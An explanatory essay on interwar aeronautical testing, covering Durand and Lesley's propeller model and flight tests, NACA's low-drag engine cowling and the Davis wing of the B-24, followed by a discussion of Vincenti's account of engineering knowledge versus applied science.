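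He also proposed a shortcut that saves two tests. If a new type of blade is tested at a pitch ratio of 0.7 and its diameter curve lies 3 percent above the one for Durand's family, the designer may assume that it will also lie 3 percent above at 0.6 and 0.8. This works only if the effect of blade type does not depend strongly on pitch. Tests of the thirteen models could not establish that, because Durand had varied width and thickness at only one pitch. Results from the complete set of 48 give it some support, since most effects kept the same direction from one pitch ratio to another, though their size sometimes changed. For instance, varying the pitch along the blade made almost no difference to the power needed at a pitch ratio of 0.9, but at 0.5 the uniform-pitch blade needed more power in six pairs out of eight.

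Taylor's charts led him to admire the Wright brothers, whose slow aircraft had two very large, coarse-pitched propellers. He thought the aircraft probably would not have flown with the small, fast-turning, fine-pitched propellers that suited aircraft of 1925.

### What similitude leaves out

Durand and Lesley's version of similitude assumes that a model and a full-sized propeller have equal coefficients when they have the same shape and the same advance ratio. Durand ran a small test of this with four propellers of the same shape, 30, 36, 42 and 48 inches across. Their coefficients were substantially the same, though the 36-inch propeller gave slightly higher values, which he attributed to a small error in its shape.

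The assumption depends on the list of causes being complete, and it wasn't. Air is sticky and compressible. Adding its viscosity μ and the speed of sound a to the list produces two more quantities without units, so that for a given shape

C_T = f(V/nD, ρnD²/μ, nD/a)

The second quantity is a form of the Reynolds number, and the third, nD/a, is proportional to the ratio of blade-tip speed to the speed of sound. A model has to match all three quantities to be an exact guide. Durand and Lesley used a scale of 1/2.72 for the comparison with flight. In ordinary air, a model of that size can't match both the Reynolds number and nD/a, because it would have to turn 2.72², or 7.4, times as fast as the real propeller to match the first and 2.72 times as fast to match the second.

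Durand considered a longer list of about fifteen variables, including the stiffness and density of the wood, since blades bend under load. He concluded that all the conditions could be met at once only if the model was the same size as the original. Even surface finish was a problem, because a large propeller that feels as smooth as a small one has roughness of the same size, when an exact scaled-up copy would have larger roughness.

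Both men therefore left some quantities out. Taylor argued that viscosity should matter less for a propeller than for a wing, because the blades churn the air so thoroughly, and that they could ignore compressibility until blade tips came closer to the speed of sound. Durand thought the errors would often be small but admitted that only experience with full-sized propellers could prove it. He had planned from the start to compare his results with those from full-sized propellers.

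### Five propellers in flight

For the comparison, Lesley supervised flights with five full-sized propellers on a Vought VE-7 biplane at NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia between May and August 1924, while Durand directed tests on models of the same five at Stanford. Three of the propellers were those in the worked example. The other two had a pitch ratio of 0.7 with narrower or wider blades.

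Lesley had no instrument that could measure thrust or torque in the air, so he inferred both. To find the aircraft's drag, the crew glided at speeds from 50 to 135 miles per hour with the propeller turning just fast enough to give no thrust. They then flew under power over the same range of speeds, climbing, level or diving. The thrust had to equal the drag plus the part of the aircraft's weight acting along the flight path. They measured the slope of that path with an instrument in a streamlined case that trailed below the aircraft on a cable. Its reading could be wrong by half a degree, enough to change the calculated thrust by as much as 17 pounds, or 4 percent in some cases.

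Lesley estimated the engine's power in flight from bench tests made before and after the flights. With the same fuel, the engine gave about 3½ percent less power after the flights than before them. With the fuel used in flight, it gave 6½ percent less than in the original test. He assumed that the power had declined steadily and interpolated between the highest and lowest power curves for each flight.

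Durand hung a model of the aircraft's nose and inner wings on piano wires behind each model propeller. The earlier charts came from propellers turning with no aircraft behind them. Over the normal working range, the body in the slipstream reduced the useful efficiency by about 3 to 5 percent. The loss seemed greater for propellers with high pitch or narrow blades, though Durand and Lesley thought they had tested too few shapes to be sure.

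The flight results were close to those from the models, but differed from them in a consistent way. Durand and Lesley found that both thrust and power were 6 to 10 percent higher in flight, with an average of about 8 percent. The efficiencies mostly agreed within 3 percent. The narrow-bladed propeller, at an advance ratio of 0.65, is typical:

| | Model with aircraft | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust coefficient | 0.043 | 0.047 |
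| Power coefficient | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| Efficiency | 73% | 74% |

Efficiency agrees better than the other two because it depends on their ratio, and errors in the same direction cancel. This helps a designer who uses the charts only to rank propellers by efficiency. It doesn't help in matching a propeller to an engine, but the effect of the error there is modest. If the 8.2-foot propeller in the worked example took 8 percent more power than the model tests predicted, the engine would turn about 40 revolutions a minute slower than planned, and making the propeller an inch smaller would correct this.

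Durand and Lesley considered three explanations. The most direct was scale effect. Size multiplied by speed was about eight times greater in flight than in the tunnel, and a published formula for how wing lift grows with this product predicted an increase close to the 8 percent they had found. They also pointed out that an aircraft flying slowly holds its nose up, so its propeller meets the air at an angle of up to 10 degrees, while the model always faced straight into the wind. The angle should raise both thrust and power, most of all at low speed, where the gap between flight and model was widest. Third, the model aircraft had no tail or rear body, but they thought these parts were too far from the propeller to matter.

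Durand and Lesley did not choose between the first two, and they could not have done so from the data. Part of the gap may not have been real. A few later model tests gave somewhat higher thrust than the earlier ones, and uncertainty about the engine could account for several percent of the power. They accepted that these corrections might make the model and flight results agree within measurement error. They asked for new flight tests with instruments that measured thrust and torque directly.

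### The limit at the blade tips

Compressibility was the other quantity they had left out. The tip of a blade moves forward with the aircraft and around in a circle at the same time, so its speed is

√(V² + (πnD)²)

The 8.2-foot propeller in the worked example has a tip speed of about 790 feet per second, or 0.7 of the speed of sound. A 3-foot model at the same advance ratio in a wind of 40 miles per hour has a tip speed of about 265 feet per second, less than a quarter of the speed of sound. The Stanford models had never come near the conditions in which compression of the air becomes important. Taylor expected "radical departures" from the usual behaviour as tips approached the speed of sound, and said he would not try to unravel them.

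Crowley and Mixson (1927), in *Characteristics of Five Propellers in Flight*, tested another five propellers on a VE-7 at Langley and found efficiencies consistently lower than in model tests. They thought the main cause was probably the higher tip speeds in flight. Durand and Lesley had found no such loss on the same type of aircraft, and had measured slightly higher peak efficiencies in flight than in the tunnel. The two results are hard to reconcile exactly, partly because blades also twist and bend in flight. Crowley and Mixson concluded that an accurate comparison would require knowing the angle of the blades while they were working.

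A designer cannot detect this limit from the advance ratio. If the aircraft in the example flew at 200 miles per hour instead of 120, with its 8.2-foot propeller turning at 3,000 revolutions a minute, the advance ratio would still be 0.715 and the chart would still give an efficiency of 75 percent. But the blade tips would be moving at about 1,320 feet per second, well above the speed of sound.

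## The NACA engine cowling and the Davis wing

Fred Weick learned the value of systematic testing from the Stanford propeller experiments, first as a student writing a paper based on Durand and Lesley's data and then as an engineer in the US Navy's aeronautics bureau. From 1926 he applied the method to the drag of aircraft engines at NACA's Langley laboratory. His group developed an engine cowling that cut this drag sharply, but nobody worked out in detail why it succeeded until the mid-1930s. In 1937 an inventor named David Davis offered an aircraft company a wing section that had surprisingly low drag but no valid theory behind it. Manufacturers used both designs before anyone properly understood them.

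### What a cowling does

In a radial engine, the cylinders stand around the crankshaft like the spokes of a wheel. An air-cooled engine has no radiator, so air flowing past metal fins on the cylinders has to carry the heat away. The Navy liked these engines because they were light, and because carrier landings cracked the radiators and shook loose the pipe joints of liquid-cooled engines. But cylinders sticking out into the airstream cause a lot of drag. Navy engineers had covered the crankcase and the inner part of the cylinders with a metal jacket, leaving the outer ends bare to keep them cool.

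A cowling is a metal shroud around the engine. In *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, Hansen traces the research to a conference NACA held for manufacturers in May 1926. An attendee whom no one could later identify asked whether a cowling could extend over the cylinders without reducing the cooling too much.

Langley would soon have the right equipment in its new Propeller Research Tunnel, which had a throat 20 feet across and an airstream of 100 miles per hour. The tunnel could hold a full-sized engine, propeller and fuselage, so Weick, who had taken charge of its design and construction, could avoid most of the difficulties Durand and Lesley had faced in scaling up results from their models.

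### Ten cowlings

Weick first fixed two extremes, a bare engine and one completely enclosed in a shape borrowed from airships, with cooling air entering at the centre of the nose. He then varied the amount of cover between them to make ten designs.

His team measured cylinder temperatures and modified each cowling until the engine ran about as cool as it did uncovered, and only then measured the drag. With the complete cowling, No. 10, some cylinders at first got much too hot. The team changed the air inlet several times, added baffles (plates that steer air onto the hottest parts) and designed an exit slot that released the air slightly faster and at lower pressure than it had entered.

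Under this procedure, a cowling that reduced drag but overheated the engine would have failed before the drag test. The procedure also made the results harder to interpret, because No. 10 differed from the other cowlings in its inlet, baffles and exit, which the team had settled by trial, as well as in how much of the engine it covered. The tests could show that the whole arrangement worked, but not how much each part contributed.

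Weick published the results in November 1928. The fuselage with a bare engine had more than three times the drag of the same fuselage with the engine removed and the nose rounded off. Conventional cowlings, which left at least the tops of the cylinders exposed, reduced the drag somewhat. No. 10 reduced it 2.6 times as much as the best of these did. The propeller worked about equally well with all the cowlings.

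Hansen also writes that No. 10 cut drag "by a factor of almost three". This is a much stronger claim, since it would mean that a cowled engine added hardly any drag. Weick's summary, which Hansen quotes, doesn't support this claim, because Weick was comparing two reductions in drag.

Langley then fitted No. 10 to a Curtiss Hawk, an army biplane, and its speed rose from 118 to 137 miles per hour. The readings scattered enough for Weick to have claimed a gain of 20 miles per hour, but he reported 19 because he didn't want people to expect too much. These speeds give a rough idea of the drag saved. In level flight, the useful power equals drag times speed, and drag grows roughly as the square of speed, so

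useful power ≈ k × speed³

where k depends on the shape of the aircraft. If the engine and propeller delivered the same useful power in both tests, k fell to (118/137)³, or 0.64, of its original value. By this estimate, covering the engine removed about a third of the drag of the whole aircraft, wings included.

### Moving the cowling to other aircraft

NACA told the press that manufacturers could install the cowling for about $25 and that the industry might save more than $5 million a year. The cowling won NACA the Collier Trophy, American aviation's main award, for 1929. But the gain from the cowling varied greatly with the aircraft and the engine's position.

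| Where engineers fitted the cowling | Result |
|---|---|
| Curtiss Hawk | 118 to 137 mph |
| Lockheed Air Express | 157 to 177 mph |
| Fokker trimotor, nose engine | about the gain expected |
| Fokker trimotor, wing engines | no gain |

Tunnel tests had already shown some signs of this. When Weick's team repeated the experiment on a smaller fuselage with an open cockpit, No. 10's advantage over a conventional cowling was more than twice that on the cabin fuselage. The cowling's effect therefore depended on the body behind it, which is an interaction. Hansen thinks the cowling would have performed much worse if Langley had first tried it on some other aircraft of the time, such as a Bellanca or a Stinson. Each aircraft needed a cowling designed to fit it.

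The Fokker result surprised the engineers, because tunnel tests had shown larger gains for a cowled nacelle (the streamlined housing of a separate engine) than for a cowled engine in front of a large fuselage. The Fokker's nacelles hung slightly below the wing, leaving a gap that widened towards the rear, and the air could not expand quickly enough to follow both surfaces smoothly. Filling the gap helped only a little.

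Weick responded with more parameter variation. His team tested models of a cowled nacelle in 21 positions above, below and within the front edge of a wing. The best position was directly in line with the wing, with the propeller well ahead of it. They again found an interaction, because a bare engine in this position reduced the wing's maximum lift, while a cowled engine increased it. A designer who chose the position using bare engines and added cowlings afterwards could easily have rejected the best arrangement.

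After 1932 nearly all American airliners and bombers, including the Douglas DC-3 and the Boeing B-17, had their engines in roughly this position. Weick's group had solved the problem without a theory of the flow, and designers could now choose among the tested positions with some confidence. But they had no comparable results for new kinds of engine or for cowlings that let the air out differently.

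### Where more testing stopped helping

Some manufacturers soon enlarged the cowling's exit opening to get more cooling air, and in the worst cases lost the entire drag reduction. Others did better with adjustable flaps around the rear of the cowling. New engines with two rows of cylinders, one behind the other, caused further problems.

Langley began a larger programme in 1931. One group varied the pitch, width, thickness and shape of the cooling fins. Another used small models to study the openings, the size of the nacelle and the curve of the cowling's front edge. The Propeller Research Tunnel team would then check the findings at full scale.

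The full-scale tests ran into trouble soon after they started in 1933. The tunnel's airspeed of 100 miles per hour matched only that of a climbing aircraft, the baffles fitted too loosely, and the drag measurements contained anomalies nobody could explain. Engineers in the industry began to suspect that something "mysterious or unpredictable" governed how well a cowling worked.

The evidence only partly supports Hansen's view that parameter variation reached its limit here. A faster tunnel and tighter baffles would have dealt with two of the three problems without any new theory. The anomalies were harder to resolve because the team mainly measured total drag and engine temperature, neither of which could show where in the flow the extra drag arose.

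Theodore Theodorsen, the Norwegian-born head of Langley's small Physical Research Division, reviewed a draft of the team's report and suggested that the probable source was the blunt rear end of the nacelle. In a 1931 report on wing theory, he had already warned that "a science can develop on a purely empirical basis for only a certain time". A NASA history reproduced by American Spacecraft describes his long-running argument with Eastman Jacobs, who championed systematic experiments on wing sections and wanted a better tunnel for them. Theodorsen thought Langley's staff needed more mathematics instead.

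Theodorsen's own cowling programme nevertheless relied heavily on parameter variation. His group built a full-sized model with a dummy engine and heated one of its cylinders electrically. They tested many combinations of more than a dozen nose shapes, about a dozen skirts (the rear part of the cowling), six propellers and two sizes of nacelle. Testing every combination would have taken more than 1,700 runs, even without the various spinners (the rounded covers over the propeller hub) they also tried. Importantly, they also measured air pressure throughout the flow, inside and outside the cowling, so they could calculate how the internal flow contributed to cooling and drag.

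They found that the early cowlings let through far more air than the engines needed for cooling, and that forcing this air through the engine caused drag of its own. Engineers at the aircraft company Vought had independently reached the same conclusion. The outside shape of the cowling made little difference to external drag, and Theodorsen's designs did no better on this than the earlier ones. But tight baffles and small exits reduced internal drag enough to make the total far lower.

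His group also confirmed that a cowled engine with good baffles could run cooler than a bare one, because the cowling made the engine work like a radiator inside a duct. Weick's team had aimed only to match the cooling of a bare engine, so they had little reason to keep modifying a cowling once it met that goal.

If manufacturers had understood the internal flow earlier, they would have responded to an overheating engine by tightening the baffles before enlarging the exit. That understanding would not have helped them decide where to put the Fokker's engines, because that problem came from the flow between the nacelle and the wing.

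### How Davis arrived at his wing section

A wing section, or airfoil, is the shape of a slice through the wing from front to back. In the 1930s most American designers chose one from a NACA catalogue of sections whose performance it had measured in wind tunnels. Vincenti's *The Davis Wing and the Problem of Airfoil Design* (1986), an article that became a chapter of his book, examines why the Consolidated Aircraft Corporation of San Diego chose a section from outside the catalogue.

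Consolidated built flying boats for the Navy and was studying wings for long-range aircraft. A wing has two kinds of drag. Induced drag comes from the air that swirls off the tips of any wing producing lift, and it depends on the wing's outline seen from above. Profile drag depends on the wing's cross-section, and Davis claimed to have a cross-section that would reduce it.

Accounts differ on where Davis got the idea for his wing. Benitez (2026), in *The Davis Wing, the B-24 Liberator, and the Self-Made Bet*, says Davis was self-taught and started from the shape of falling water drops. Vincenti traces Davis's inspiration to the Magnus effect, the sideways force on a spinning object moving through air. According to Vincenti, Davis's method was essentially an exercise in geometry, with no valid basis in the physics of air. It gave him equations for a family of wing sections, with constants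 he could set as he liked.

Davis then tried to find the best constants by experiment. He had no wind tunnel, so he borrowed a large Packard from the chief sound engineer of the MGM film studio. He mounted his models upright above a flat board on the roof, which isolated them from the air disturbed by the car. As the car drove at high speed, he photographed a bank of gauges that showed the pressure at points on the model's surface.

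Davis tested a number of sections between 1935 and 1937, then decided that finding the best one this way would take the rest of his life. By his own account, he sat in a chair for three days and concluded "on theoretical grounds", which he did not explain, that the constants should be plus one and minus one. He checked the resulting section on the Packard and was satisfied. His search had produced one promising design but had not shown how performance varied across the family.

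### The Caltech tests

Consolidated had a model of the Davis wing tested at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in August and September 1937, alongside a model of its own design that used NACA sections. The results were so striking that Clark Millikan, the professor who reported them, said his staff at first suspected an experimental error.

The main surprise was how much the Davis model's lift increased with each degree the wing tilted up into the airstream. Friction should keep this increase below the value calculated for frictionless air, but the model's increase practically equalled it. Theodore von Kármán, the laboratory's director, pointed out that the usual calculation was only approximate and that a more accurate one gave a higher value, so the result did not contradict theory. The increase was still 6 percent greater than for the best wing the laboratory had tested before,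 and Millikan could not explain why.

Consolidated was more interested in the Davis wing's drag than in its slightly steeper rise in lift, which is of little use to a designer. At the lift needed for long-range cruising, the drag was about 10 percent lower than that of Consolidated's own model. The percentage saving for a complete aircraft would be smaller, because the fuselage, tail and engines also cause drag.

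To check their work, Millikan's staff confirmed that the two models had matching outlines and tested the Davis model twice more, some weeks apart, with nearly identical results. The Consolidated model had a poorer surface finish, so they polished it until it was as smooth as the Davis model and tested it again, but its performance was still ordinary.

Smoothness alone therefore could not explain the Davis model's advantage. Roughening the Davis model would have shown whether the advantage still depended on smoothness, but the tests Vincenti describes did not include this.

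Millikan worried that scale effect might account for more of the difference than the shape did. The models had long, narrow wings that had to fit in a tunnel 10 feet across, so the wings were unusually short from front to back. Durand and Lesley had also suspected a scale effect in their propeller tests.

### Why Consolidated used the wing on the B-24

Consolidated's president, Reuben Fleet, was apparently less cautious, and reported the results to an admiral about three weeks after the tests. Benitez describes another comparison, from August 1938, in which the Davis wing performed 20 percent better, but does not say by what measure. Consolidated then put the wing on a prototype flying boat.

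In early 1939 the Army Air Corps asked the company to build Boeing's B-17 bomber under licence. Fleet instead offered a new bomber with the Davis wing and said it would fly farther and carry more bombs. Lower drag at cruising speed was especially valuable for such an aircraft, and the thick wing also had room for more fuel. The bomber became the B-24 Liberator, and American factories built 18,482 of them.

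### Laminar flow

The later explanation for the low drag is that the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the wing's surface, stayed laminar (flowing in smooth sheets) over more of the wing than usual. This layer is usually laminar near the front edge and becomes turbulent farther back, which causes more friction. The same effect reversed the ranking of Vincenti's two triangular wings. Air generally speeds up and its pressure falls as it approaches the thickest part of a wing, and falling pressure helps keep the boundary layer laminar. The Davis section was thickest farther back than most, and its boundary layer stayed laminar over about the first 20 to 30 percent of the distance from front to back, compared with 5 to 20 percent on most sections of the time. DreeseCode calls it the first airfoil to get low drag this way, though Davis had not intended it.

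Tests at Langley suggest that the low drag was not just an effect of small models. Abbott and Turner (1941), in *Lift and Drag Tests of Three Airfoil Models with Fowler Flaps*, compared three sections that Consolidated was considering for a later bomber, the XB-32. The models measured 24 inches from front to back. Most of the tests used air compressed to 3 or 4 atmospheres, which raised the Reynolds number to about 6 million. The Davis section had favourable drag at the lift coefficients (lift adjusted for speed, air density and wing area) for cruising and climbing. A newer NACA low-drag section had less drag up to a lift coefficient of about 0.7, but more above it unless it had a suitable flap.

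This only partly answers Millikan's worry, because Abbott and Turner did not test a conventional section alongside the others. Their tunnel also had exceptionally smooth air, which helps the boundary layer stay laminar.

### Did the gain survive in service?

The low drag measured on the model probably did not carry over in full to the bomber. Small bumps can make a laminar boundary layer turbulent, and a bomber's wing has joints, rivets and dirt that a polished model lacks. Consolidated used flush rivets on the upper surface of the B-24's wing to limit this, but Benitez reports that later tests found that small amounts of roughness near the front edge significantly increased drag. Euroavia Forlì-Bologna, an aerospace students' association, goes further, saying that the rougher production wings were only negligibly better than the old NACA sections.

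The best flight evidence comes from a different aircraft, the P-63A fighter. Hush-Kit's *The Theory, the Myths, and the Few Fighters* (2026) describes 1945 tests in which the boundary layer became turbulent near the front edge of the wing. After engineers carefully sanded, primed and painted the surface, the flow stayed laminar over 60 percent of the distance from front to back. A similar comparison between a polished B-24 and one in ordinary service would show how much of the Davis wing's advantage remained in service.

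Benitez says that the B-24 generally flew faster and farther than the B-17 and carried a more useful load, but this does not settle the question because the two bombers differed in much more than their wing sections. The B-24's long, narrow wing reduced induced drag whatever its section, and a thick wing can hold extra fuel even if the flow over it is turbulent.

The Caltech results gave Consolidated good reason to expect low drag from a smooth wing of the shape tested, subject to Millikan's doubts about scale. They did not show that drag would stay low on the rougher surfaces that came with mass production and wartime service. An engineer who knew that the saving came from laminar flow would have tested the effect of roughness before relying on the 10 percent, and could have told the factory how smooth the front of the wing had to be.

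Once engineers knew the cause, they could also design for laminar flow deliberately. NACA developed a series of laminar-flow wing sections, and North American Aviation chose one in 1940 for the P-51 Mustang fighter. Keeping the wing smooth remained a problem. Euroavia names the Mustang as another aircraft affected by surface roughness, although Hush-Kit credits its wing with significant benefits, particularly when cruising at high altitude.

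## Vincenti's argument and how much theory the tests used

Vincenti used the Davis wing and the Stanford propellers as evidence that engineers do more than apply scientists' discoveries. He published the propeller study in *Technology and Culture* in 1979, with the subtitle "A Case Study in Technological Methodology", and made it a chapter of *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) under the heading "Data for design". The philosopher Mario Bunge was a well-known defender of the view Vincenti opposed. According to the summary in *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, 2025), Bunge held that technological knowledge consists of applied science and craft knowledge of how to get results.

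### The argument step by step

Vincenti's argument has three premises.

1. Designers need numbers. To match a propeller to an engine and an aircraft, they must know its thrust and the power it takes at each speed.
2. Theory could not supply these numbers accurately enough when Durand began his tests.
3. Parameter variation did supply them.

Vincenti concluded that engineers had gained reliable knowledge without deriving it from science, and that technology is therefore "not the same as or entirely applied science".

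The first premise is hard to dispute. In the worked example, three propellers that all suited the same engine ranged in efficiency from 68 to 79 percent, a difference no designer could have judged by eye. The third premise also holds, if designers allow for Durand and Lesley's finding that thrust and power were 6 to 10 percent higher in flight. The second premise needs more checking, because designers did have theories of the propeller.

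Whether Vincenti's conclusion follows from his premises depends on what "applied science" means. If it means deducing designs from theories that scientists already have, the propeller charts are clearly not applied science. But it could also mean using scientists' methods on a practical problem, which his premises don't rule out. The Stanford tests would be a good example of applied science in this second sense, with their controlled conditions, carefully checked instruments and complete set of 48 models.

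Vincenti knew that scientists also vary one condition after another, but he thought engineers did it so that they could go ahead with design work without a useful quantitative theory. According to *Walter Vincenti*, a memorial by the Society for the History of Technology, he similarly regarded what the builders of the tubular railway bridge across the Menai Strait learned as engineering knowledge, quite different from the theoretical insights of scientific research.

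He also objected that the applied-science view rules out in advance that engineers have knowledge of their own. The philosopher Joseph Pitt (2001), in an article also called *What Engineers Know*, explains this objection with the pyramids of Egypt and the roads of ancient Rome. Their builders managed without science, but anyone who defines technology as applied science cannot ask what knowledge of their own those builders had.

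### Six categories of knowledge

Vincenti sorted what design engineers know into six categories. The table illustrates them with examples from the propeller case.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | A propeller blade works like a wing moving in a circle |
| Criteria and specifications | The speed the aircraft must reach |
| Theoretical tools | Dimensional analysis, blade element theory |
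| Quantitative data | Durand and Lesley's charts |
| Practical considerations | How closely a carver can shape a wooden blade |
| Design instrumentalities | Picturing the blade as a row of separate slices |

Quantitative data can be descriptive or prescriptive. Descriptive data record how things are, as the Stanford charts do. Prescriptive data give the values a design should have, such as the rim speed Smeaton recommended for overshot wheels. A performance map is descriptive, so a designer needs a goal to derive a recommendation from it.

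Vincenti also listed seven activities that produce engineering knowledge: transfer from science, invention, theoretical research by engineers, experimental research by engineers, design practice, production and direct trial. Parameter variation is a form of experimental research by engineers. Transfer from science is only one of the seven, though the list does not show how much each contributes.

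Some technologies depend less on data than propeller design does. When de Vries, in *The Nature of Technological Knowledge*, applied Vincenti's categories to a technique for making computer chips, he found that quantitative data played little part. In 1967 Else Kooi, a chemist at the Dutch company Philips, discovered by accident that a layer of silicon nitride stops the silicon beneath it from oxidising. He saw that this could be used to make very flat circuits, then spent years dealing with cracks, unwanted bumps and other defects. Kooi measured thicknesses, temperatures and voltages, but because he was looking for a process that worked, he mostly needed to know whether a change made things better or worse, not by exactly how much.

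At the end of the book, Vincenti proposed a general model of how engineering knowledge grows, in which engineers produce variations, test them and keep those that work. He called the variations "blind", meaning that engineers cannot fully foresee how they will turn out, not that they choose at random. Engineers can test a design directly by building and flying it, or "vicariously" through a calculation or a wind tunnel test. The early French aircraft builders did little analysis and had to choose designs mainly by flying them, while the Wright brothers ruled out many possibilities beforehand. The Stanford charts likewise let designers compare dozens of propellers without carving any.

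Scientists also propose ideas and discard the ones that fail, so this model alone doesn't distinguish engineering from science. Vincenti tentatively suggested that the difference might lie in the standard by which engineers select ideas and in their substitutes for direct trial.

### Theory in the planning of the tests

Durand and Lesley relied on theory to decide how to record their results. For each propeller shape, testing every combination of five settings each of air density, turning speed, diameter and forward speed would take 625 measurements. Plotting the thrust coefficient against the advance ratio let them cover the same range with five measurements, as long as viscosity and compressibility did not matter.

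Dimensional analysis is much less help in choosing which features of the blade to vary, because it shows only that shape matters. Blade element theory points to the angle, width and cross-section of each slice of the blade. Durand chose to vary pitch, blade width, outline and camber, which together cover all three. But he might have arrived at the same list from his naval experience, since shipbuilders had long tested model propellers.

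### How well blade element theory predicted the results

Blade element theory could also produce numerical predictions, and Durand and Lesley checked them against tests of 80 of their own models. *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* describes how they represented each blade by its cross-section at five distances from the hub, which took 48 section shapes for the whole collection. The California Institute of Technology then measured the lift and drag of small wings with these shapes.

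Their sample calculation includes a slice 13 inches from the centre of a 3-foot propeller with a pitch of 2.7 feet. In each turn, the propeller advances 1.5 feet and the slice travels 6.81 feet around its circle.

- The slice is tilted at the angle whose tangent is 2.7/6.81, which is 21.6 degrees.
- Its path through the air slopes at the angle whose tangent is 1.5/6.81, which is 12.4 degrees.
- It therefore meets the air at the difference between them, 9.2 degrees.

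At that angle the matching wing had about 11 times as much lift as drag. Lift L acts at right angles to the path and drag D acts along it, so for a path angle a

thrust = L cos a − D sin a

resistance to turning = L sin a + D cos a

Adding up these forces along the blade gives the thrust and torque of the whole propeller, and in this example an efficiency of 66 percent.

Durand and Lesley deliberately left out the corrections for air that the blades have already disturbed. They hoped the resulting errors would be regular enough for one simple adjustment to remove them.

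The errors were too irregular for that. Of 300 calculated power coefficients in the normal working range, 153 were too low and 147 too high, and the average error was 7.6 percent. Calculated efficiencies were wrong by an average of 3.2 percentage points. The theory usually gave too little power for narrow blades and too much for wide ones, but Durand and Lesley judged the errors too "capriciously distributed" for the theory to provide more than rough estimates and comparisons.

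The 7.6 percent error in the calculations was harder to correct than the similar gap between model tests and flight. Propellers in flight consistently took about 8 percent more power than the tests predicted, so a designer could add 8 percent to the tunnel figures and be close. The calculations were too high only about half the time, so no single allowance could correct them. An error of 3 points in efficiency also matters when the best two propellers in the worked example differ by only 4.

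Other researchers were trying to improve the theory. *The General Theory of Blade Screws*, another NACA report, promises an "exact quantitative analysis" of how a propeller works. Wood and Glauert (1918) were more cautious in *Preliminary Investigation of Multiplane Interference Applied to Propeller Theory*. They pointed out that the usual British calculation depended heavily on an empirical factor for how the blades disturbed the air, and tried to work out this disturbance by treating the blades as a set of wings staggered one behind another.

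### Reworking the propeller data

In *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, Max Munk, a theorist working for NACA, looked for the physical mechanism behind their results. He plotted the nominal speed of the air behind each propeller against the speed of its blade tips, expressing both as multiples of the flying speed. The plot was a straight line in the range used for flight. Its slope depends mainly on the effective width of the blades, and its position on their effective pitch. Munk could therefore summarise each propeller's behaviour in that range with two numbers, and a designer could estimate both for a new propeller of a similar type. The numbers had a physical meaning, but Munk still had to get them from the tests.

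Fred Weick, who later ran the cowling tests, used Durand's data on the thirteen later propellers to correct blade element theory. In *Propeller design*, he began with lift and drag measurements from wings in a high-speed wind tunnel and British corrections for interference between the blades. The calculation came close to the test result for a propeller with a pitch ratio of 0.9 at an advance ratio of 0.70.

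| | Calculated from wing data | Measured on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Power coefficient | 0.0617 | 0.0631 |
| Efficiency | 79.2% | 78.2% |

Weick then worked backwards from the measured values to find the lift and drag that would have made the theory match them. In this case, lift had to rise by about 1 percent, and the ratio of lift to drag had to fall from 19.6 to 18.4. He did the same for the other tests and drew curves through the results. With these curves, the theory reproduced the power and efficiency of all thirteen propellers to within 2 or 3 percent.

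Such close agreement was not guaranteed, even though the calculation looks circular because Weick took the lift and drag values from tests of the same propellers. If the theory had been badly wrong, propellers of different pitch would probably have needed different lift values for the same section at the same angle. For the propellers of standard thickness, the lift values all lay close to one smooth curve, which Weick took as a sign that the method was essentially correct. The lift-to-drag ratios were more scattered, but he thought experimental error could explain this.

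The corrected theory was most useful for combinations that Durand had not tested, such as wide, narrow or thick blades at pitch ratios other than 0.7. Weick's estimates had a physical basis, unlike Taylor's shortcut, but he did not report tests of the new combinations. As evidence that the estimates were good enough, he said that the methods had "proved satisfactory in use".

Weick still needed an empirical allowance for full-sized propellers. The first part of *Propeller design* works through the example of a propeller 10 feet across, turning at 1,800 revolutions a minute. The theory gives a power of 467 horsepower. Weick added 15 percent to get 537 horsepower, because the propeller's tips move at 944 feet per second, much faster than those of the models, and a fuselage stands behind it.

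Navy designers continued to use section data obtained in this way. *Navy propeller section characteristics as used in propeller design* calls its values "artificial" because they come from propeller tests and are used to make the calculations come out right. Theorists later produced better methods. In the 1930s Glauert combined the blade element approach with the one based on the moving air, in *Aerodynamic Theory*, a six-volume work edited by Durand. Adkins and Liebeck later refined such calculations so that the procedures for designing and analysing a propeller agreed exactly.

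### In what sense the tests were "without theory"

Durand and Lesley had some theory to work with, whereas Stephenson had none for the buckling of his bridge. They could use dimensional analysis to choose the axes of their charts, but they had to find the curves by testing.

But the tests were necessary because blade element theory did not predict their results accurately enough. The propeller case is therefore mainly like Vincenti's triangular wings, where a theory existed but gave the wrong numbers. His second premise is correct only if it means that designers had no sufficiently accurate theory, rather than no theory at all. This distinction mattered in practice because Weick could still use the theory to extend the tests.

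### Is engineering knowledge a separate kind?

In his 2001 account of the supersonic wing tests, Vincenti gave theory a larger role. The tests covered 19 related wings and were meant to find out how far designers could trust a new theory. Parameter variation was used here to assess a theory, as it was when Durand and Lesley checked blade element theory against their own propellers.

Vincenti called this work engineering science. Researchers do it in much the same way as other science, but to serve practice, which includes design, manufacture and operation. He cited the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that such knowledge would lose all interest if the devices it concerned stopped being useful. This distinguishes engineering science from other science by its purpose, but doesn't settle whether the knowledge it produces is different in kind.

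Pitt makes the bolder claim that engineering knowledge is more reliable than scientific knowledge. He judges knowledge by whether people can act on it successfully. Scientific claims get their meaning from theories, so when scientists abandon a theory, they lose some of what they thought they knew. Engineers collect solutions in reference books, and a good table of stress calculations works anywhere if the user allows for local conditions. Pitt thinks a good cookbook of this kind comes close to being universal and certain, even though people use "cookbook engineering" as an insult.

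The history of the Stanford data partly supports him. Durand and Lesley, Munk, and Weick analysed the measurements in different ways, and they remained useful as the theory changed. But it is often hard to know which local conditions to allow for. Durand's charts give the same efficiency for a propeller whether or not its tips exceed the speed of sound, and engineers needed some theory to see that tip speed might matter. Stress calculations also depend on a theory of how materials deform.

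Pitt adds that engineers with similar training and experience don't flatly contradict one another if they make the same assumptions about conditions. Crowley and Mixson's flight results conflicted with Durand and Lesley's, which makes his claim harder to defend. Pitt could reply that the conditions differed, but nobody at the time could say exactly how.

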